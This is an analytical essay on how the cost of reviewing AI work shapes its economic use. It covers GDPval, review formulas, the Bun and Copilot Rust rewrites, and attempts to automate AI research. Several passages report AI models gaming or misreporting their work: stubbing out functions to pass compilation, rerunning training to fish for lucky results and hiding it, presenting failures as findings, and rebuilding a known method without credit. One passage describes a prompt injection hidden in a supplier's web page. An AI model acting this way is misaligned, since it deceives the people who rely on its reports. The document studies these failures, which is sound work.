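Patwardhan and colleagues also consider a person who keeps asking GPT-5 for a new version until one is good enough. This raises the speed advantage to 1.39. The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on others, each extra attempt wastes almost two hours of the person's time.

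### What the formula leaves out

In some respects the formula underestimates AI. It assumes that people redo a task from scratch whenever AI's product loses the comparison, but a losing product can still be usable. When other experts looked at GPT-5's failures, they rated about 29 per cent bad or catastrophic. They thought most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's version, and in 23 per cent of cases they preferred GPT-5's. If people redid only the bad and catastrophic products, they would redo about 18 per cent of all tasks, and AI would make them 2.2 times as fast.

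The formula also includes no time for reviewing the human expert's work. If a supervisor spent the same 109 minutes reviewing it, the speed advantage would rise only from 1.12 to 1.20. Review might also take less time in an office than it did in the study, because the person who asked for a report already knows what it should contain.

Other omissions favour AI. GDPval's requests spell out the context in full, whereas a real manager may just ask for "the usual report". When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

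They also leave out the cost of catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 3 per cent of GPT-5's failures were catastrophic, or a little under 2 per cent of all its outputs. Reviewing every output at $86 each would pay for itself by preventing these failures alone if the reviews caught all of them and each would otherwise have cost more than about $4,700.

### Newer models and stricter standards

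Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, and on some well-defined tasks they now do better than the people who might check them. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) describes a test in which Mercor, a supplier of expert labour, had 12 junior accountants do simplified accounting tasks without AI. They averaged about 37 per cent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 got everything right in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

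Mercor has a commercial interest in such results, and its test covered only four tasks, but the test raises the question of who should check the AI's work. Suppose Claude gets every task right, and a junior accountant who gets 37 in 100 right redoes the work as a check. The two will disagree on the other 63, and someone more senior will have to settle each of these false alarms.

Results are much worse on less tidy work. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Epoch AI praised GDPval's realism but called such benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs. Its researchers then tested AI on their own jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data centre research and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about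 as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. They point out that this is still a failure, because an editor would have rejected or revised every product if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models.

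A second round in November 2026 included the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard for an employee. Eleven tasks at one research organisation are a small sample, but the standard is more demanding than GDPval's, which only requires a model to do better than one professional did.

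The time saved by AI work that scores 65 per cent depends on how long a person takes to fix the remaining 35 per cent. With GDPval's average times, a person who can fix the faults in 35 per cent of the original time finishes 1.6 times as fast as without AI. But Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier criteria first. If the missing parts account for 80 per cent of the work, the person would be quicker without AI.

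The savings come all at once, when the AI's output no longer needs repair. Epoch AI's researchers removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task.

Other tests rank the models differently but don't establish how much review their work needs. SemiAnalysis runs a test called GDPx, with 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first. They argue that GDPval, which covers fields chosen by their share of the economy, should instead cover those where the best models will matter most.

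Some faults are hard to find because every sentence in the work is true. In one case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a woman who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A reviewer who checked each statement in the advice would have missed the omission unless they already knew the rule.

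### Why checking may stay expensive

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu base a theory of the whole economy on the gap between the cost of doing work and the cost of checking it. They assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power gets cheaper and recorded knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time, on experience that takes years to acquire, and on how soon mistakes become apparent. An insurer, for example, may discover a badly drafted exclusion only when a customer sues five years later.

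Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work. The examples are from the imaginary insurer.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe industrial": adding up a month's claims | "Runaway risk": forecasting claims 20 years ahead |
| Hard to automate | "Human artisan": repairing a damaged antique | "Pure tacit": judging whom to trust as a business partner |

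People first adopted generative AI for chat, images and short pieces of code, which they can judge in seconds.

Given these assumptions, the model implies that what AI can do grows faster than people's ability to check it, and that the amount of trustworthy output depends on how much checking is available. It also implies that firms will knowingly release unchecked work. Suppose 2 per cent of an insurer's AI-written letters contain a mistake that costs $6,000, of which the insurer pays $1,500 and its customers bear the rest. The average harm is $120 a letter, so society gains from an $86 review that catches every mistake. But the insurer's own share is only $30, so it saves $56 a letter by skipping the review. Competitors that skip it can charge less, which makes it harder for a careful insurer to continue.

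The widening gap mostly follows from the assumptions that one cost falls exponentially and that human time limits the other. The important question is whether AI can also make checking cheaper. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that AI checkers share blind spots with the AI they check and so create false confidence. That depends on the particular models, and tests can contradict it. The best AI code reviewer, for instance, found almost two-thirds of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Software can also do parts of a professional review fairly easily, such as confirming that every court case cited in a legal draft exists, but it is less clear that it can tell whether the draft should have cited a different case.

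Catalini and his co-authors also expect the supply of qualified checkers to shrink. They assume that people become experts by doing routine work, so a firm that automates its junior jobs will later run short of senior staff. Mercor's result gives firms a reason to automate those jobs. But the prediction depends on people having no other way to learn, and the paper suggests that practice in AI simulations could train them faster.

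### How much to leave unreviewed

Firms don't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the average cost per piece of work:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba)

Here *a* is the share of the work that goes out unreviewed, *c* is the cost of reviewing one piece, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed piece if its errors don't spread, and *b* describes how errors spread. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's web page containing a hidden instruction to ignore a rival. The agent places 40 overpriced orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page might have placed one.

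The first part of the formula falls as the firm reviews less, and the second part rises faster and faster. The total is lowest where the two changes cancel out:

−c + h + 2bha = 0, so a = (c − h) ÷ 2bh

With *h* = 0.3*c* and *b* = 1.5, the best share to leave unreviewed is 0.7 ÷ 0.9, or 0.78. (The book describes this harm, *h*, as a third of the review cost, *c*, but a third would give 0.67.) If *h* is greater than *c*, the formula gives a negative number and the firm should review everything. If *b* is zero, the firm should always review either everything or nothing.

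Using GDPval's $86 as the cost of a review shows what the choice is worth.

| Harm per unreviewed piece | Best share unreviewed | Cost at the best share | Cost of reviewing all | Cost of reviewing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25.80 (0.3c) | 78% | $62.60 | $86 | $64.50 |
| $68.80 (0.8c) | 8% | $85.30 | $86 | $172 |

If the firm reviews nothing, it loses less than $2 per piece in the low-harm case but doubles its costs in the high-harm case. A firm that does not know which case it is in should therefore lean towards reviewing, because the most it can lose by reviewing everything is about $23 per piece, compared with $87 for reviewing nothing.

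This is a conceptual model. Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated its parameters, and they offer only the shape of the curve. The formula also assumes that the firm picks pieces to review at random and that reviewers catch every error. A real insurer would do better to review the largest payments first. In some cases it may have to review the work, because European data protection law restricts automated decisions with legal effects on a person. The book treats such decisions as work that always needs review.

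### One check for several steps

A firm can also reduce checking by giving AI several consecutive steps and reviewing only the final result. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes a model of this by Demirer and co-authors, separate from Demirer's study of software releases. The model divides a production process into steps. People do each step themselves, do it with AI's help, or leave it to AI and supervise the outcome. In the model, when AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the last one, so longer chains need less checking per step.

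An invented example shows how this can lead to abrupt change. Suppose a monthly claims report takes ten steps, and each takes a person six minutes. Checking any AI result takes 20 minutes, however many steps went into it, and if the result is wrong, AI repeats the chain and the person checks again. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* steps needs 1 ÷ pⁿ attempts on average, so it takes

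20 ÷ pⁿ minutes of human time

At 89 per cent reliability, a chain of all ten steps takes 64 minutes of checking, slightly more than the 60 minutes of manual work it replaces. Shorter chains with people doing the rest are no better than manual work either, so the firm uses no AI, just as it would at, say, 80 per cent. At 90 per cent, the full chain takes 57 minutes, less than any other arrangement, so the firm hands over all ten steps at once.

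The order of the steps matters, as well as how many of them AI can do. If people have to do the third, sixth and ninth steps, perhaps because a regulator requires it, the other seven are split into groups of one or two. Giving AI a group of two saves 12 minutes of work but adds a 20-minute check, so even perfect AI isn't worth using. If the seven steps came in a row, AI with 95 per cent reliability would replace 42 minutes of work with 29 minutes of checking. An insurer might therefore have to rearrange a process before it can use AI that already works, which adds to the set-up cost.

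Longer chains of agents also lose more of the original request. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover from one agent to the next loses 3 per cent of what the person wanted, a figure used only for illustration, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose 26 per cent. One check at the end is enough only if the checker can spot an error made several steps earlier.

### What reviewers miss

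*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three small studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser. Groups of 12 people tried to verify the agent's work from a record of its steps, and the results suggest that people often can't.

The first group ran three tasks at the same time. One was to calculate how much a family would save over four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer that the participant had not corrected. On a recipe search, five of ten attempts went wrong, in most cases because the agent had not scrolled down to a relevant part of the page. The record was long and repetitive, and participants found it hard to follow again after working on something else.

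The second group compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and did best with a summary organised around what the task required. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had taken a reasonable approach. A sensible-looking method evidently made them less likely to check whether the agent had carried it out properly.

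Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The third group found errors faster with it, and the improvement was about two-thirds of the typical difference in speed between people. However, they did not become meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

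Groups of 12 are too small for precise estimates, and an accountant checking accounts might do better than an office worker checking aquarium prices. But the results suggest a weakness in measuring supervision by review time. The new interface would lower *c* in the formula without reducing the number of errors that get through. If reviewers prevent only half of the harm, an $86 review is worth paying for only if the expected harm exceeds $172, ignoring any spread of errors.

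While the agent was working, participants also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer. Even with better models, a person would still have that reason to check the result.

### How checking depends on the model

Some models need much more review than others because they are much less trustworthy. In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes how often agents cheated in 25 test scenarios. An agent writing a report might cheat by inventing a figure instead of looking it up.

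The table shows the results of the formula for unreviewed work at these rates if each undetected case of cheating costs a firm $600, a review costs $86 and always detects cheating, and *b* is 1.5.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected harm | Best share to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | $5 | 0% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | $25 | 17% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | $48 | 74% |
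| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | $305 | 100% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | $377 | 100% |

Gray Swan's rates come from safety tests and may well be much lower in ordinary office work. The table also excludes honest mistakes, which would make some review of GPT-6.2 Astra's work worthwhile too. But the differences can easily outweigh the price of computing power. A firm that switches from a model that costs 76 cents per task to a free one, and then has to review everything, saves 76 cents per task and spends up to $86 on review.

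A firm that moves AI to a new kind of work has to review a lot of that work to estimate the expected harm. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one report in 100 contains a serious error, its staff would have to check about 300 reports in a row without finding one. At GDPval's average of 109 minutes and $86 per review, that would take 545 hours, or almost three weeks for five reviewers, and cost about $26,000. If the reviewers miss half of the errors, they would have to check about 600 reports. A new model may have different faults, so the firm would have to repeat at least some of the checks whenever it changed models.

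## Rewriting large programs that can be tested automatically

A firm that moves AI to a new kind of report may need weeks of expert review before it can trust the results. Rewriting a program in another language needs much less review, because the old program shows what the new one should do, and software can check most of the result. In 2026, engineers used AI to rewrite several very large programs, and these projects are the best evidence that AI labour can sometimes move to new work at almost no extra cost.

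### How one engineer moved Bun to Rust

Bun is a tool for running and testing JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, explains how he moved its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig leaves programmers to release memory by hand, and Bun often leaked memory or crashed because someone had forgotten to do so or had done it twice. Rust prevents many such mistakes. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which employs him and bought Bun in 2025.

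Sumner began by talking to Claude for about three hours about how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the conversation into a written guide, and agents added a list of how long the program needs each piece of data. Sumner read both and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. The project started on 3 May, and by the end of 4 May the agents had added more than 750,000 lines. None of the code worked yet, but the switching delay was about a day.

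For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults, and a fourth fixed them. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. Up to 64 copies worked at once. The copies then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, got Bun's basic commands to run, and started on the tests.

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript, so they could run on the Rust version unchanged. On one operating system, the test suite had 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed. Two days later 23 did, and on 14 May every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

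Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and reading their output. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Early on, for example, the agents kept undoing one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later he asked them to get the program to compile, and they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones. Empty functions compile, so successful compilation alone is a poor measure of progress. Before merging the new version, Sumner checked that the tests were running and that the agents hadn't skipped any.

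The tests still missed some faults. Sumner lists 19 known cases in which something that used to work stopped working, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust left a safety check out of the finished program, as it is designed to do, but the check contained a step that the program needed. In another, an agent had left in a temporary number that cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some users' projects exceeded the lower limit.

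After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began feeding random input to parts of Bun around the clock, which led to about 15 more fixes. But the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one. It was soon in wide use because Anthropic built it into Claude Code. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code.

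### GitHub's slower route

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting platform, rewrote the program that runs its Copilot agent. Stephen Toub, the Microsoft engineer who led the work, describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). The project produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust, about as many as Bun's 780,000, but took 14.5 weeks, roughly nine times as long as Bun's rewrite.

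The method probably accounts for much of the difference. Sumner replaced everything at once, because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Toub replaced one component at a time while his colleagues kept adding features to the same program. *Making the migration affordable* (Mark Downie, 2026) reports that the work arrived in 128 pull requests and that existing tests of the whole program ran against the new code throughout. For one component, Toub divided the work among 15 agent sessions, each with its own copy of the code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub published 135 releases along the way. The risk was therefore spread across many releases instead of being concentrated on a single day.

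GitHub advertised the project as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says this is true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the connections to other software. Nobody read all 800,000 lines. Doing so would take one person 40 weeks of full-time work at 500 lines an hour, which is a generous guess.

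### What the people cost

Sumner puts the AI bill at $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and thinks the port would have taken three engineers about a year by hand. Toub's AI bill was about $120,000, and he spent roughly three weeks of his own time. He estimates that a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents. To compare these figures, the table uses the assumption in The Pragmatic Engineer's *We need to talk about migrations with AI* that an engineer costs $300,000 a year.

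| | Bun | Copilot program |
|---|---|---|
| AI bill | $165,000 | $120,000 |
| Lead engineer | $9,000 (11 days) | $17,000 (three weeks) |
| Other engineers (a guess) | $138,000 | $84,000 |
| Total with AI | $312,000 | $221,000 |
| Estimated cost without AI | $900,000 | $1.5–3 million |

The guess for Bun is that three engineers spent all eight weeks between the merge and Sumner's article on repairs and clean-up. For GitHub, the guess is that two colleagues spent half their time on the work for 14.5 weeks, and that the "whole team" would have had five members. Toub is a senior engineer and probably costs more than $300,000 a year, but even at $1 million a year, his three weeks would cost only $58,000.

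Up to the merge, Sumner's pay was about 5 per cent of the cost of the Bun port, and computing power was the rest. That is close to the assumption in GATE and similar models. In OpenAI's GDPval test, by contrast, checking a piece of work cost over a hundred times as much as having AI produce it. If the guessed cost of repairs is included, people account for almost half of the port's total cost, but that total is still about a third of Sumner's estimate for doing the port by hand.

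Both estimates of the cost without AI come from people whose employers sell AI agents, and nobody checked them by doing the work by hand. They don't look inflated, though. In 2021, around ten engineers at the software company Sentry took a year and a half to convert 95,000 lines from JavaScript to TypeScript. The Pragmatic Engineer puts the cost at $2 million to $4 million, or at least $21 a line. Sumner's estimate for rewriting Bun by hand comes to less than $2 a line.

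The value of the rewrites is harder to estimate. Sumner writes that his team would never have spent a year on the port, and that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old bugs. Bun got a port for about $300,000 that it had not considered worth $900,000 and a year without other improvements, so the $900,000 should not be counted as money saved.

### Rebuilding the code of old video games

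Game companies usually sell the finished program and keep the source code, the version that programmers can read and change. Hobbyists reconstruct this code to modify or preserve games. In the strictest form of this work, matching decompilation, they write code, compile it with the original developers' tools, and compare the result with the published game. The code passes only if every instruction is identical and in the same order. A computer can make this comparison as often as an agent needs.

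Matching a moderately sized game used to take several volunteers years. Koebler (October 2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that decomp.dev, a website where hobbyists followed one another's progress, was closing because AI had made the work so easy that the community had fallen apart. The site's anonymous administrator still thinks good results require human guidance and code review.

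Part of the reason may be that code can produce the same instructions as the original without being readable. Willison quotes a description of a good match as code that a programmer of the game's era would plausibly have written, which the automatic comparison can't judge. The comparison also doesn't help someone who wants to run an old console game on a PC, because the new program has to differ from the original. The administrator complains that people using AI rush out "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of this kind. Those people may be careless, but they also have no equally strict test for their work.

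### What the old program supplies

In all three cases, the old program served as a specification. An insurer's staff have to explain to an agent what it should do when a customer has two policies, but an agent porting Bun can read the old code to find out what the new code should do. This helps only if something prompts the agent to look. For example, one of Bun's 19 faults was a crash on text with a stray byte at the end, which the old version had ignored.

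The agents also had everything they needed from the start. Bun's code and tests were already in one place, and Sumner didn't have to wait for a security department to approve access to customers' records. The game hobbyists needed little more than the game and a suitable compiler.

Mistakes also did little harm. Sumner's agents lost one another's work and helped crash the machine several times, but users noticed none of it. Even after the merge, the new version went out first as a trial release. An agent that made as many mistakes while learning to pay insurance claims would send money to the wrong people.

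Automatic testing doesn't by itself remove the need for human supervision. Early in 2026, a developer of the web browser Ladybird ported part of its JavaScript engine to Rust and required both versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. Willison quotes him as saying that producing 25,000 lines took about two weeks and hundreds of small prompts. A few months later, Sumner's agents produced about 30 times as many lines in less time. Ladybird had extensive tests too, so the difference probably came from better models and Sumner's greater willingness to let them work alone.

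### Who paid for the tests

Code review takes time for every change, while a test takes time to write but can then be rerun for almost nothing. If Bun's 60,624 tests took an average of ten minutes each to write, which is only a guess, they took about 10,000 hours in total. At $150 an hour, that is $1.5 million, several times the cost of the port. Bun's programmers wrote the tests over several years to catch mistakes in their everyday work, so the tests added nothing to the cost of the port. The port also benefited from Sumner's five years of experience with how Bun works, and from his having ported part of it by hand from another language in 2021.

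A company with few tests would pay much more. If it had to spend even $500,000 on tests before letting agents rewrite a program like Bun, the project would cost about $800,000, and the advantage over doing it by hand would almost disappear. However, the company could use the tests again for the next rewrite.

Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who says that programming languages used to lock a project in. Hashimoto concludes from the port that Bun could now probably move to almost any language in a week or two. Code written in Zig has become much less specific to Zig, in the sense used for the aerospace plants. The tests are still specific to Bun, so they make it easier to move AI labour from one version of Bun to another but don't help move it to an insurer's accounts.

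### How much other work could be tested this way

There seems to be no good estimate of the share of economic tasks with these features. Even within programming, rewrites are a special case. Engineer's Codex points out that the makers of a new product often can't say in advance how it should work, so they have nothing to test it against. Rewriting is also finite. Once agents have rewritten every program on a firm's list, however long, the firm has to find other uses for its computing power.

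Old programs can be incomplete specifications too. Osmani warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026) that some of what matters in an old system lies outside its code, including what other teams have come to expect. For example, an insurer's accounts department might rely on a file that the claims program happens to produce before six every morning. A new program could pass all the tests but produce the file at noon, too late for the accounts department.

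AI can help create the missing tests. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that extracts testable rules from an old program and runs the old and new versions on identical inputs. It also inserts faults to check whether the tests detect them. According to Willison, Amazon used a large number of agents to build a local imitation of many of its cloud services, with 29,684 commits in the first three weeks. Programmers can now test software against the imitation without a paid account, so failures cost less.

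Outside programming, the easiest tasks to test this way are calculations with a record of past answers. An insurer using AI to rebuild its premium calculator could run 100,000 old quotes through both versions and investigate every difference. It could test an agent that decides disputed claims in a similar way, but the old decisions would include mistakes and favours to good customers, so a difference would not show whether the agent or the old decision was right. When the insurer changes its rules, the old answers are no longer the right standard for either task.

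Whether a firm should build an automatic judge depends on how much review it replaces. Suppose one costs $200,000 and can replace the $86 review in GDPval. It pays for itself after about 2,300 pieces of work. If it instead replaces a six-minute check that costs $5, it takes 40,000 pieces to break even. If the rules change so much that the firm has to rebuild the judge every year, the firm needs that much work every year.

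## Automating AI research inside the laboratories

Davidson expects AI to take about three times as long to spread through the economy as to become capable of the work, but he makes an exception for AI research. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he predicts that regulation will matter less in AI research than elsewhere and that laboratories will want to use their own AI. He therefore expects the use of AI in research to keep up fairly closely with its capabilities, despite some delays. He expects this for research on both chips and software, although he thinks the incentive to use AI is strongest for software.

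Automating AI research matters more to takeoff models than automating any other task, because AI that does research speeds up the development of better AI, which can then do more of the research. In Davidson's simulations, this feedback makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast, so it lasts three years instead of seven or eight.

### Why set-up might be cheap

A laboratory already has most of what engineers have to build for an insurer. It owns the model, the training data and the research software, and can retrain the model if it keeps making the same mistake. Its staff know what the model does well, often because they trained it. The laboratory doesn't need an outside customer to approve access to records or agree on what counts as a working agent. A failed experiment wastes computing time but harms no customer. The laboratory also does enough research to spread the cost of set-up over many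 tasks.

It is less clear that supervision takes little effort. An agent porting Bun could compare the new program with the old one, but nobody knows the answer to a research question in advance.

### Asking AI to invent a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a new method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The test compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by humans, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

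On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain over a strong older method, but Sol's method made training much slower. After adjusting for the extra time and excluding improvements outside the task, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and even that seems to have come from copying known methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although its write-up reported one.

Fable 5 and Sol both made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs, which vary by chance. If the scores have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat a typical run by about 1.5 points on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out.

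Researchers therefore had to check every result. Checking can use chips as well as people's time, because the surest way to tell a real gain from a lucky one is to run the training again. If a researcher who costs $300,000 a year takes a week to review a submission, the review costs about $5,800. The 3,000 hours of chip time for rerunning the training would cost $6,000 at $2 an hour.

The main problem in this test was still the AI's lack of ability. Honest write-ups would have made checking quicker, but there were hardly any working methods to find. Supervision will matter more once some methods work, because researchers will have to tell them apart from those that only seem to work.

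Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but didn't mention that it had. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when the researchers gave it the paper, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too. These later results can't show whether Astra could have invented the method, and a test based on one invention is a small sample.

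### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model was built for. Each agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would submissions to a leading conference.

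The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened three times, to fix a fault in the scaffolding, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents dropped those ideas after small, unconvincing tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

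More computing power would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. By the usual division, each had ample compute for one AI researcher, but neither could do a researcher's job.

It is harder to say how much supervision would have helped, because people gave the agents no scientific guidance. A supervisor could have checked in after five hours and told the agent to keep exploring. If that had been enough, a few minutes of supervision would have prevented the failure. But if the agent had dropped the next idea just as quickly, the supervisor would have ended up doing the research. The second outcome seems more likely, because the agents received plenty of criticism from AI reviewers and mostly responded by adding caveats.

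The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, so a laboratory could have discarded these papers without anybody reading them. Supervision would then take very little human time, provided the reviewer also recognised good papers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether it did, because they had only two papers, both bad.

They also tried to have AI do some of the set-up. After pilot runs, they asked Fable 5 to improve the scaffolding, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and missed the main problems.

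Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. However, another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different scaffolding failed in much the same way. Developers have since released stronger models, which might do better. It is also unclear how much of a laboratory's work resembles these questions. Agents are much better at work with a measurable goal, such as making training run faster.

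### How much faster is research already?

Laboratories report very heavy use of AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he has met now leave almost all their coding to it. The Decoder reports that, according to Anthropic, people make a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work. It also reports that token output per researcher at OpenAI more than doubled with GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Yet according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

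Most of these figures measure use, and a researcher can use twice as many tokens without discovering anything sooner. In staff surveys, employees estimate their speed-up directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports an average speed-up of about fourfold in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026. But METR (2026) had serious doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including about its sample size, its framing and people's poor record of judging their own speed-up.

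METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the last problem with an experiment that randomly assigned people to work with either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everybody had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This compares a newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much faster either is than working without AI. The task also had an automatic score, unlike the questions in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

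The most influential estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public version still includes Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On that scale, Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

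In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project turn this into a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI, which matches 2^0.8. They had thought it very unlikely that the figure would be that high by November 2026. The new estimate was the largest single reason they brought forward their forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

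| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in staff's self-reported speed-up | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Everyone in the group now expects this AI to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The methods are not fully independent, because they rely on recent trends at the leading laboratories, especially Anthropic. The February date also depends directly on METR's estimate.

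### What doubled progress implies for researchers

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. She notes that models improve through both better software and more training compute. If each normally accounts for half of the improvement and only software speeds up, software has to advance three times as fast for total progress to double.

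Better software in turn requires both research labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that

software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiments, tripling software progress takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. The table applies the same calculation to the range of METR's estimates, assuming that AI labour causes all of the acceleration.

| Total progress | Software progress | Research labour |
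|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra suggests a figure of about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the speed-up from internal models at about twelve. This agreement is weak evidence, because the range in the table is so wide that many other answers would have agreed as well. If the laboratory also increased its experiment compute faster than before, the labour figure should be lower.

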